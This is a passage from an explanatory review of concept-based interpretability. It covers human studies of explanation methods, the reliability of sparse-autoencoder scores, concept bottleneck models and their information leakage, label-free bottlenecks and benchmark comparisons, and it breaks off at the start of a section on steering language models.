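| Best of six kinds of heatmap | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, with a heatmap for each concept | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

With CRAFT's full explanations, people correctly predicted the husky network's output 91 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 66 percent without explanations. This is the clearest evidence that discovered concepts can help people understand a network. But the husky task suits concept explanations unusually well, because one concept, the background, largely determines the output. On the leaf task, CRAFT was barely better than the best heatmap.

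No explanation helped people with the foxes. Colin and colleagues had suggested that heatmaps fail on such tasks because they show which parts of an image the network uses but not what it detects there. Knowing that the network uses the ears is little help when two foxes have similar faces. CRAFT does show what the network detects, but people did no better with it than without it. Either its concepts were too coarse to separate the foxes, or the network's errors do not follow a pattern that people can learn from 15 examples.

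ACE's results show the limits of the easier tests. People recognised its concepts almost perfectly in the odd-one-out test, but the method helped them only slightly with two of these tasks and may have misled them on the third. The comparison is not exact, because the networks and images were different. Still, people can easily recognise a group of similar wheels whether or not the network's answer depends on wheels.

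In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) reported an even less favourable result. They created artificial images so that they knew exactly which attributes influenced the network, then asked 240 people to identify those attributes. People who only compared various images with the network's answers did better than people who received concept-based explanations. Many studies leave out this simple alternative, so their participants may seem to learn from an explanation what they could have learned from the examples alone.

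Convincing explanations can also make people trust wrong answers. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods on 950 people. Two of them, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, classify birds by comparing parts of an image with prototypes from the training set. When participants saw a wrong answer with its explanation, they believed the answer 54 percent of the time for ProtoPNet and 63 percent for ProtoTree. When they had to pick the correct answer out of four by comparing the explanations, they succeeded 55 percent of the time for ProtoPNet and 34 percent for ProtoTree, while guessing would give 25 percent. For ProtoTree, people's ratings of how well an image matched a prototype barely correlated with the network's ratings (0.06). A SENN also uses prototypes to explain its concepts, so the same misunderstanding could arise there, although neither ProtoPNet nor ProtoTree is a discovery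 method like CRAFT.

The number of concepts matters too, and Ramaswamy and colleagues later used the HIVE framework to look for the ideal complexity of concept-based explanations. In HIVE's pilot studies, ProtoTree's full tree had already overwhelmed participants with its 511 decision points and up to ten steps for one bird, so the researchers showed them the earlier steps and asked them to make only the last two decisions. An explanation drawn from a dictionary of 73,728 entries has to be at least as selective.

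### Good scores for partly random dictionaries

Human studies are slow and cover few concepts, so most researchers rely on automatic scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether those scores distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations and counted how many of the known directions each one found.

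When all 3,200 directions were equally common, the TopK version found 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, which applies its limit to a batch of examples rather than to each one, found only 3. Yet it explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions, so the other versions failed because of how they learn.

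In a more realistic test, some directions were active in about 6 percent of examples and others in only a few per million. All four versions explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK found 43 percent of the directions and the others found between 7 and 9 percent, almost all of them common ones. This is a serious weakness when the goal is to find rare but important concepts, because an autoencoder can rebuild most activations well without them.

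With real activations, nobody knows the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the network was random. In one version the dictionary stayed at its random starting values, in another the encoder did, and in a third the dictionary could change only a little. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, these baselines came close to the trained versions:

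| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with single entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This is strong evidence against the scores, because a measure that barely distinguishes a learned dictionary from a partly random one is not a reliable test of whether the learning succeeded. It is weaker evidence against the concepts themselves, because every version still learned something. Even where the dictionary could change only a little, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any true direction. The language model itself was also trained normally, so even an arbitrary direction in its activations may respond to texts that have something in common.

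The choice of score could also change which autoencoder a researcher considers most interpretable. Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 image autoencoders, one for each combination of three designs, three networks and three datasets. All of them rebuilt the activations well, explaining 89 to 99 percent of the variance, but their average autointerpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. These scores showed no clear relation to the monosemanticity score, although both are supposed to measure whether people can interpret an entry.

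The odd-one-out test is a more promising automatic measure. When language models took the same test as Paulo and Belrose, the best model's scores for each entry correlated at about 0.85 with the human scores, though they usually made entries look slightly less clear. It has not yet been checked whether the automated test can distinguish trained dictionaries from partly random ones.

### Concepts that change with strength or with the training run

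Most names and prototypes come from the inputs that activate a concept most strongly, and may not fit inputs that activate it weakly. Paulo and Belrose divided each entry's activations into ten groups by strength. In the strongest groups, people picked the odd text out 78 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent overall. Weak activations were harder to interpret, but the clearest entries remained fairly clear even at low strengths.

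They also tested whether an entry means the same thing at every strength. This time all five texts activated the entry, but one did so at a different strength from the rest. If strength made no difference to the meaning, the odd text could only be found by guessing, which would succeed 20 percent of the time. A language model found a weak example among four of the strongest 51 percent of the time. Some entries may measure degree, as an entry for "water" might respond more to an ocean than to a puddle. But if the texts differed only in degree, the model should also have been able to find a strong example among four weak ones, and it could not. A name based on an entry's strongest examples may therefore not fit the others.

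Retraining the autoencoder can also change the concepts. Rocchi and colleagues describe how small changes in the sparsity, the dictionary size or the random starting values can produce very different concepts with nearly the same reconstruction error. In the zebra example, changing the limit from two concepts to one added "striped animal on grass" without making the reconstruction any worse. There are theoretical reasons why a good fit cannot determine which concepts to use, but the instability is also a practical problem. If a lender's auditor named the concepts in one dictionary, the names might not apply to the next one, even if the lender's network had not changed.

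Some newer designs try to limit which directions an autoencoder can learn as concepts. An archetypal autoencoder applies the constraint from archetypal analysis, so its concepts have to stay close to real activations. It can still learn a concept that mixes stripes and grass if the examples mix them too.

A Matryoshka autoencoder divides its dictionary into nested groups. Each group includes the smaller ones and is trained to rebuild the activations by itself. This encourages the first entries to capture broad concepts and the later ones to add detail. In the CLIP study, Matryoshka autoencoders usually had higher monosemanticity scores than BatchTopK ones. For example, when the dictionaries had as many entries as the layer had units, the best Matryoshka entries scored between 0.83 and 0.86 in three of the layers tested, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for BatchTopK. The network's own units scored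 0.01.

These figures describe the best entry in each dictionary, so they are a poor guide to a typical one. They also favour larger dictionaries, which have more chances of a high score. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, the Matryoshka version was among those that found only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions. It found somewhat more of the moderately common directions than its rivals but missed some of the most common ones. So an autoencoder can produce some very clear concepts and still miss most of those that generated the data.

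## What does a concept bottleneck with labelled concepts do differently?

When a network discovers its own concepts, people have to work out afterwards what each one means. In a supervised concept bottleneck model (CBM), people first choose the concepts and label them in the training examples, and the network then learns to predict them. Early versions were less accurate than ordinary neural networks. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea and largely closed the gap.

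### From input to concepts to answer

In a CBM, the task predictor f receives only the values from the concept encoder h:

answer = f(h(x))

To turn an ordinary network into a CBM, a designer gives one layer exactly as many units as there are concepts and trains each unit to match one label. Training involves two penalties. The concept loss measures how far the concept values are from the labels, and the task loss measures how far the answer is from the correct one. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways:

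- **Independent training:** the encoder learns to predict the concept labels, and the task predictor separately learns to predict the answer from the true labels. The task predictor receives the encoder's values only once the model is in use.
- **Sequential training:** the encoder learns first, and the task predictor then learns from the encoder's values.
- **Joint training:** both parts learn together by minimising task loss + λ × concept loss.

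With λ close to zero, joint training produces an ordinary network that ignores the concept labels. A very high λ gives much the same result as sequential training. In all three cases, the model needs concept labels only during training.

### The bird and knee experiments

One of the two tasks was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The other was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

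| Model | Birds identified correctly (%) | Bird concepts correct (%) | Typical error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0 | 96.6 | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7 | 96.6 | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1 | 96.9 | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 82.5 | – | 0.441 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on bird images but not on knee X-rays. The sequential model did as well with about a quarter of the X-rays as the ordinary network did with all of them.

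Koh and colleagues explain this advantage with a simplified case in which all relationships are linear. Suppose the input has d features, there are k concepts, and the noise in the concepts and the answer has variance σ_c² and σ_y². With enough training examples, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

((k/d) × σ_y² + σ_c²) / (σ_y² + σ_c²)

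With 10 concepts, 1,000 features and an answer four times as noisy as the concepts, this is (0.01 × 4 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.21. Concept labels therefore help most when there are few concepts and their labels are more reliable than the answers.

When each species' typical background changed after training, the joint model identified 51.8 percent of the birds, compared with 37.3 percent for the ordinary network. This is probably because several species share each concept, so the encoder is trained on examples of it against several backgrounds. But Norrenbrock and colleagues, who used a different base network, found no such advantage for a bottleneck with labelled concepts.

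### Correcting a concept

Because the answer depends only on the concept values, a person can correct one of them and see how the answer changes. Suppose a model has to distinguish two species of cuckoo with these weights:

| Concept | Weight for black-billed cuckoo | Weight for yellow-billed cuckoo | Predicted value | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black bill | 3 | −3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| White tail spots | −2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
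| Brown back | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The black-billed cuckoo scores 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.9 = 0.6 and the yellow-billed cuckoo −0.3 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.2, so the model chooses the yellow-billed cuckoo. A birdwatcher notices that the bill is black and changes the first value to 1, which is called an intervention. The scores become 3.3 and −1.5, so the model now chooses the black-billed cuckoo.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted values with the true labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of concepts, such as all the concepts about wing colour. They describe the bird results as optimistic, because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species don't all look the same.

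Independent models benefited most from corrections, since their task predictors had learned from true concept labels. Corrections made a joint model with a very low λ slightly worse. On the X-rays, corrections helped less when the task predictor was linear than when it was a small neural network, although the two had been about equally accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain this result. If it holds generally, choosing a linear predictor because it is easier to read makes corrections less effective.

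### Which explanations are global?

When the task predictor is linear, people can read its rule for getting from concepts to an answer, and the same rule applies to every photograph. The bird model's predictor has 22,400 weights (112 concepts × 200 species), but a birdwatcher interested in one species needs only 112 of them. The knee model also uses the same rule for everyone, but that rule is a small neural network, so people can't read it directly. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 papers on concept bottlenecks and found that linear predictors are by far the most common.

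The labels also fix the intended meaning of each concept, but the encoder's values may not match that meaning for a new input. People can test this by comparing the values with labels. The joint model predicts bird concepts with 96.9 percent accuracy, which still leaves three or four wrong concepts in a typical photograph. The encoder remains unexplained, as in a SENN.

Corrections would be less useful in a SENN, which has no fixed rule. If someone corrected the value for "black bill", the SENN would still compute the relevances from the original photograph. On handwritten digits, a SENN's concept values also barely affected its accuracy.

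A SENN also may not represent the concepts that experts use. Koh and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict the ten knee concepts from a SENN's internal values. The typical error was 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network and higher than the bottleneck's 0.53.

### How a concept value can carry extra information

The advantages of a CBM depend on each value carrying information only about the concept it is named after. These values can be hard, meaning either 0 or 1, or soft, such as 0.83, which expresses the encoder's confidence that the concept is present. Soft values usually make the answers more accurate, but they can also carry information about the answer that is unrelated to the concept, which is called leakage.

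Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate leakage with a model that has to distinguish cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so true labels cannot separate them. But suppose the encoder produces slightly different soft values:

| Animal | Fur | Tail | Rounded values | 100 × (fur − tail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
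| Cat | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1, 1 | +2 |
| Dog | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1, 1 | −2 |

A task predictor that takes a positive score in the last column to mean "cat" is right both times, with 88 percent confidence, but it could only guess from the rounded values.

Joint training rewards this trick. If both values were 0.82 for every animal, the usual concept loss would be 0.3969 and the task loss 0.693. Moving the values to 0.83 and 0.81 increases the concept loss by only 0.00015 but reduces the task loss to 0.127.

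The resulting explanation is misleading because the weights of +100 for fur and −100 for tail make fur look like strong evidence for a cat, although dogs have fur too. Correcting a concept value can also make the prediction worse. If a user looks at the dog and correctly changes "fur" from 0.81 to 1, the score rises from −2 to +17, and the model's probability for "cat" rises to almost 1.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

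H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The leakage is the uncertainty about the answer y that remains when someone knows the hard values c, minus what remains when they also know the soft values ĉ. If cats and dogs are equally common and always get the values in the table, the hard values leave one bit of uncertainty and the soft values leave none, so the leakage is one bit. The leakage can be larger, because a soft value rounded to two decimals can take 50 values from 0.51 to 1.00 that all mean "present". A single concept could therefore distinguish 50 classes without ever being wrong about whether the concept is present.

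### Early evidence of leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee models with only one of the ten concepts. Predicting the grade from the true value of the tenth concept gave a typical error of 0.80. A joint model with that concept alone had an error of 0.44, close to the 0.42 it reached with all ten, so its single value must have carried much more information than the concept itself. Independent models with the same concept had an error of 0.79, almost the same as predicting from the true value.

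Leakage can also occur when the encoder learns without seeing the answers. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true concept labels were always "no" and could not help. Yet a sequentially trained model was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The soft value for "is a 4" reflects how close an image is to the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it also varies with the shapes of other digits. A 9, for example, may look more like a 4 than a 0 does.

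In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concept labels for only two of them. A classifier given those two true labels ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5 percent of the time, counting ties as half. A jointly trained CBM did so 99.9 percent of the time, so its two concept values must have carried information about the third concept. Adding an unlabelled value for the missing concept did not reliably fix this, because the extra value often recorded something else.

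### Was there ever a bottleneck?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss requires each value to encode its concept, but nothing in the objective stops the value from encoding other information about the input, so in the worst case a single value could encode the whole input.

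Their clearest example uses computer-drawn scenes, in which models had to identify an object's shape from labelled concepts that carried little information about shape. An ordinary CBM was 100 percent accurate, compared with 29.7 percent for a model that passed only hard values to its task predictor. The ordinary CBM must therefore have relied on leaked information.

They also measured how much the concept values reveal about unlabelled properties beyond what the labelled concepts reveal. In the same scenes, the values removed 20.6 percent of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, even though orientation was irrelevant to the task. For relevant properties, the figure was 18.1 percent in these scenes and 18.5 percent on CIFAR-10, but only 3.8 percent on birds and 1.4 percent on animals.

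The title is therefore too strong if it means that the bottleneck never restricts anything. The answer still depends only on the concept values, and in some datasets those values contain little extra information. But high concept accuracy cannot rule out leakage, because every concept was correct in the cat and dog example.

### Concepts that respond to the wrong part of an image

A concept's predicted value can also match its label for the wrong reason. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to see which pixels influenced each bird concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" missed the legs. The researchers acknowledge that saliency maps may not suit this purpose, so the maps alone are weak evidence.

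Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested spatial grounding more directly in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by covering parts of each image. If "tail colour" depends on the tail, covering the tail should change the concept's value and covering another part should not. In bird images, covering the relevant part changed concept values by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and covering an unrelated part changed them by 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the tail colour correctly with the tail hidden. The difference was larger for photographs of everyday objects, where the average change was 0.144 for relevant parts and 0.095 for unrelated parts.

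The way Koh and colleagues prepared the bird labels may contribute to this. Because individual labels were unreliable, they gave all birds of a species the same labels by majority vote. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as black-winged. An encoder that recognises a crow by its head can therefore predict all the other labels correctly without detecting the features they describe. It would be accurate on typical crows but wrong about a crow with white wings, where a concept-based explanation would be most useful.

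Raman and colleagues also created simple images in which triangles and squares appeared independently of one another in fixed positions. Covering a shape changed the predicted value of its own concept by 0.50 and those of other concepts by only 0.05, so the model relied mostly on the correct part of the image. But the most disruptive changes the researchers found outside a shape's position changed its concept's value by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. These worst-case changes may never occur naturally.

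Training on more varied combinations of concepts made the values more consistent across ordinary images. Neither adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images, nor a penalty on large weights reduced the worst-case changes below 0.6 without lowering accuracy.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for leakage is independent training. A task predictor trained only on zeros and ones cannot learn to use the difference between 0.83 and 0.81. But the independent model of Koh and colleagues was four percentage points less accurate than their joint model at classifying birds.

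Hard values remove the small differences, but they also discard genuine uncertainty. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tries to keep this uncertainty by making several randomised predictions of each concept and rounding each to yes or no before averaging. On artificial data in which the concepts carried no information about the answer, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, the level expected without leakage.

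Another weakness of hard models is that they usually predict each concept separately, so they may consider "fur" and "scales" both fairly likely for the same animal. Havasi and colleagues let each prediction depend on the concepts already predicted, which they call an autoregressive model. Their results on birds show how misleading the accuracy of the answers can be:

| Model | Species correct (%) | All 112 concepts correct (%) |
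|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1 | 0.1 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7 | 47.9 |
| Soft, independent | 72.8 | 48.1 |
| Hard | 79.5 | 68.0 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.7 | 81.4 |

The first model almost never got every concept right, but it identified the species about as well as the last one. The comparison somewhat favours the hard models, which trained for longer and had a more flexible task predictor. The autoregressive model took about 4.6 hours to train, while the soft models took less than an hour.

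For tasks in which the labelled concepts are not enough, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel, a set of unlabelled yes-or-no concepts that the model learns. This restored most of the lost accuracy, and corrections still worked. Users can switch the side channel off when they need an answer based only on named concepts. When it is on, people again have to interpret some of the concepts in the explanation.

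Almudévar and colleagues keep soft values but limit what they can contain. They add random noise to each value z and, for a yes-or-no concept, a penalty of

γ × ½(z − t)²

where t is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty, which draws all examples of a concept towards the same value. On this scale, the confidences 0.83 and 0.81 correspond to 1.59 and 1.45. That difference of 0.14 is hard to detect in noise with a standard deviation of 1.

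With a medium γ, accuracy on birds was 77.4 percent, almost the same as the 77.6 percent of an ordinary CBM, and measured leakage fell from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. A high γ reduced leakage to 2.4 percent and accuracy to 73.5 percent. On the computer-drawn scenes, a high γ eliminated the measured leakage, but accuracy fell from 100 to 30.1 percent. Such low accuracy is to be expected from concepts that contain so little information about the answer, so a designer who needs better accuracy has to find better concepts.

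### The price of labels and the limits of a vocabulary

Labelling ten concepts in every knee X-ray takes more than 360,000 judgements, and the bird model used about 1.3 million labels. Skirzynski, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that very few real-world datasets include concept labels. Labelling is easier to justify when experts already examine each case. Koh and colleagues suggest that asking a doctor for a few more notes on an X-ray may be cheaper than finding another patient to examine.

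Even perfect labels can leave out information the task needs. Suppose the lender labels income, debt and years in the job, but applicants with seasonal work are also more likely to miss payments. A hard model cannot use this fact, so it makes avoidable errors. A soft model might record seasonal work as a slightly higher value for "debt". An auditor would then see a reasonable weight on debt without knowing that it partly penalises seasonal work.

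The best-known experiments largely avoid this problem. Radiologists use the ten knee concepts to assign the grade, and the true concept values predict it with a typical error of only 0.16. Havasi and colleagues used a hospital task in which the answer was a warning score that doctors calculate from the concepts. Good results on such tasks don't show that a labelled vocabulary would be enough where nobody knows what determines the answer. Knab and colleagues note that people rarely know all the relevant concepts in advance, and that very large sets often contain redundant concepts and are harder to read.

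Labels can also leave the meaning of a low value unclear. For the concept "outdoors", a value of zero might mean that the scene is indoors, that there is little evidence either way, or that the information is missing. Knab and colleagues warn that correcting a concept by setting it to zero is therefore ambiguous.

### Taking concepts from a language model

Label-free bottlenecks can be trained without anyone labelling the concepts in each image, though training still requires the correct class for each image. In the version that Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model first lists features that might help recognise each class, such as "a red breast" for a robin. CLIP or a similar network then measures how closely each phrase matches an image, and the bottleneck learns its concept values from these scores. A linear task predictor learns to predict the class from these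 values.

Knab and colleagues distinguish the step of deciding which concepts to use and what they mean from the step of connecting them to patterns in the data. With labelled concepts, people do the first step and provide examples for the second. With discovered concepts, an algorithm finds the patterns first, and someone names them later. A label-free bottleneck is a middle case because it starts with names, as a labelled one does, but has no human labels to confirm that each value matches its name.

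Rocchi and colleagues show how similar the designs are mathematically. If a is the list of a network's activations for an image, each concept value is

c = σ(a · w + b)

where w is the concept's direction, b is a constant and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A labelled bottleneck learns w from concept labels. A label-free one derives w from a phrase and uses no concept loss, and another variant takes w from a sparse autoencoder.

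A concept can therefore have a clear name and still be poorly grounded. Raman and colleagues tested a label-free model that identified 74.6 percent of birds correctly, compared with 67.1 percent for their labelled bottleneck. But covering the relevant part of a bird changed the label-free model's concept values by 0.053, almost the same as the 0.052 change from covering an unrelated part, so a value called "red breast" may reflect the general appearance of robins. Knab and colleagues, citing *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026), caution that such models may replace the need for concept labels with a need for suitable pretrained networks. This matters most in specialised fields such as medicine, where a general network may be unable to recognise what a phrase describes in an X-ray.

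Label-free vocabularies can also become too long to read. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts from discovered concepts instead and keeps only those that help reproduce an existing model's answers. It matched or exceeded that model's accuracy with about a tenth as many concepts as earlier label-free methods. The shorter list is easier to inspect, but people again have to name its concepts.

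## How do discovered and labelled concepts compare, and can they be combined?

People do the work of labelling concepts before training, but they interpret discovered concepts afterwards. A fair comparison would build both kinds on the same base network and give them the same tests. The broadest benchmark of concept bottlenecks does neither, but it shows how each kind fails. Smaller studies compare the two more directly, and several models combine them.

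### What high concept accuracy can hide

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, tested six bottlenecks with labelled concepts and five with discovered ones. They used the photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, and two datasets in which the concepts are parts of objects: PartImageNet, with 158 classes and 40 parts, and Pascal-Part, with 20 classes and 89 parts. All the labelled models had the same type of base network. These are their percentages of correct answers:

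| Model | Concept values | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 73 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard bottleneck | soft | 70 | 71 | 80 |
| Concept embedding model | soft | 73 | 75 | 81 |
| Bottleneck with added noise | soft | 74 | 72 | 83 |
| Autoregressive bottleneck | hard | 72 | 9 | 58 |
| Stochastic bottleneck, two versions | hard | 73 and 73 | 10 and 10 | 70 and 52 |

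On PartImageNet, every model predicted at least 98 percent of the concepts correctly, but the hard models classified only 9 or 10 percent of the images correctly. The gap arises because parts such as "quadruped head" and "quadruped foot" show that an animal has four legs but not which four-legged animal it is. Even a classifier given the true concept labels was right only about 12 percent of the time. The concept accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds. An average training image shows about three of the 40 parts, so a model that always answered "absent" would get 92 percent of the concepts right.

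The standard bottleneck's 71 percent cannot come from the named parts alone, so most of it must be leakage. Alshami and colleagues measure leakage for each concept by taking the share of uncertainty about the answer that the predicted value removes and subtracting the share that the true label removes. They then average the results over all concepts. The hard models leaked almost nothing by this measure. The soft models leaked more, though the researchers think accurate concept values limited the amount. But the average can be low even when the total leakage is high. If each of 40 values leaked a different 2.5 percent of the information about the answer, the average would be only 0.025, although the values together would determine the answer completely.

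### Concepts in the wrong place

To test spatial grounding, the benchmark draws a heatmap for each labelled concept and calculates how much of the heat falls inside the region that people outlined. With one common heatmap method, the share was 26 to 40 percent on birds, 11 to 17 percent on PartImageNet and 6 to 7 percent on Pascal-Part. Heat spread evenly over the image would score about 7 percent on PartImageNet and 5 percent on Pascal-Part, because that is the average share of the image that the parts cover. The Pascal-Part heatmaps were therefore barely better than evenly spread heat. Another heatmap method gave 53 to 68 percent on birds, and on two of the three datasets there was, on average, little agreement between methods about which model was best.

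A second test avoids heatmaps by using synthetic birds in which one feature replaces another, as if a robin had a blue breast. The models detected the new feature only 28 to 34 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, and recognised that the old feature was absent 50 to 61 percent of the time. They had apparently memorised which features go with each species. Training encourages this because all birds of a species have the same labels.

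The researchers also removed concepts one by one, starting with the most influential, and averaged the accuracy over the removal steps. On birds, the average was 10 percent for the standard bottleneck and 47 percent for the concept embedding model. A concept embedding model spreads its evidence over many concepts, so a short list of concepts explains less of its answer.

Alshami and colleagues combine leakage, poor grounding and overlap between concepts into a single "intervention risk" score. Soft models were more accurate than hard ones but had a higher risk. However, the score is calculated from a formula and does not measure what happens when someone corrects a concept.

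### How the discovered concepts scored

Three of the five models with discovered concepts use sparse autoencoders: Discover-then-Name, MSAE and CFM. MSAE and CFM use the Matryoshka version, which arranges its concepts in nested groups. D-CBM groups similar image segments, and SALF-CBM relies on a network trained on images and text.

Without labels, the benchmark can only measure whether the image regions that activate a concept look alike. Its semantic coherence score is the average similarity between these regions, measured with a separate vision network. All five models scored low, especially on the two datasets with small parts. On 5,000 everyday photographs from the MS COCO collection, the average ranged from 0.16 for SALF-CBM to 0.35 for MSAE.

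Low similarity can mean that a concept's regions vary slightly in many ways, or that they fall into separate groups, such as wheels and eyes. A second measure, the visual polysemanticity score, tests for such groups among the 15 images that activate a concept most. On the everyday photographs, 33 percent of CFM's concepts had separate groups by this measure, compared with 38 percent of D-CBM's, 39 percent of MSAE's, 62 percent of Discover-then-Name's and 65 percent of SALF-CBM's. The Matryoshka models did well overall, although D-CBM, which has no autoencoder, slightly outperformed one of them.

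This ranking depends on the measure. Both Matryoshka models were among the worst on an older score, which is based on a language model's descriptions of the regions. Alshami and colleagues designed their own score after noticing that the older one contradicted earlier user studies, so the new score's agreement with those studies is weak evidence for it. They also asked 45 people to judge 60 concepts. These judgements had a correlation of 0.51 with the new score and 0.18 with the old one, which favours the new score, although it still differs considerably from people's judgements.

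All three sparse autoencoders scored high on a measure of how distinct their concept directions are, but random directions would score about 0.99 in a space of 768 dimensions, the size used by Discover-then-Name. Duplicates also barely affect the measure, since an exact copy of one direction among 6,144 would lower that direction's score by less than 0.0002.

Removing a few influential concepts sharply reduced accuracy in most of the models, so those models' answers depended on a small set of concepts. A complete explanation would still be long, because an average bird photograph activated 95 concepts in CFM, 256 in MSAE and 615 in Discover-then-Name.

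These results do not show whether discovered concepts are better or worse than labelled ones, because the benchmark scored the two groups mostly on different measures. It scored both on coherence and on the effect of removing concepts, but the coherence scores used different heatmaps and different ways of choosing images. The base networks also differed, so a better score might only reflect a better network.

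### Rebuilding labelled concepts from discovered ones

Rocchi and colleagues make a closer comparison by looking for both kinds of concept in the same activations. Since a labelled bottleneck and a sparse autoencoder both represent concepts as directions, a few discovered directions might add up to a labelled one. For each labelled direction v, the researchers choose non-negative amounts α of the dictionary entries D to minimise

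‖v − αD‖² + λ‖α‖₁

The second term favours using only a few entries. Coverage is the total squared length of the rebuilt directions divided by that of the labelled directions.

Suppose a dictionary contains stripes = (2, 0, 1) and grass = (0, 1, 1). This example omits the second term for simplicity. A labelled direction of (4, 1, 3) is exactly 2 × stripes + 1 × grass, so its coverage is 1. For a labelled direction of (0, 0, 1), the closest combination is 0.11 × stripes + 0.44 × grass, with a coverage of 0.56.

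The researchers also tested how well a linear formula predicts the labelled concept values from the discovered ones (R²), how far the most active concepts in each image correspond (F1), and how similar individual concepts are in direction and activity (alignment). A perfect score is 1 in each case. As a check, they compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones that still had their random starting values:

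| Base network and images | Autoencoder | Coverage | R² | F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | Trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50, birds | Random | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Trained | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Random | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | Trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
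| DINOv2, ImageNet | Random | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The random dictionaries had much higher coverage in every case. Their directions are spread widely, so combinations of them can approximate almost anything, while a trained dictionary concentrates on patterns in the data. High coverage is therefore not evidence that an autoencoder has found the labelled concepts.

The R² values are more encouraging, especially on ImageNet, where training more than doubled them. They show that the discovered concepts contain much of the information in the labelled ones, although extracting it may require a formula that uses many entries. The low F1 and alignment scores suggest that few labelled concepts correspond to a single discovered concept.

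The autoencoder's design made a large difference to coverage, which on birds with ResNet-50 was 0.25 for the TopK version, 0.54 for the archetypal one and 0.73 for the standard one. Larger dictionaries and less sparse codes improved coverage and R², but made individual entries less similar to the labelled directions. The best compromise was a dictionary with about twice as many entries as the layer has units.

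Rocchi and colleagues treat the labelled concepts as a partial reference, not as the truth. People chose them, with biases and a limited vocabulary, so a discovered concept that matches none of them may still be sound. A labelled concept can also fail to match its name. If a bottleneck's "breast colour" actually tracks the species, as the synthetic birds suggest, an autoencoder that doesn't reproduce it has not necessarily failed.

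### Steering language models

In language models, researchers can also compare concepts by their effects. *AxBench* (2025) tests steering, which means getting a model to include a given concept, such as baseball, in its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

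3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, as when a fluent answer never mentions baseball.

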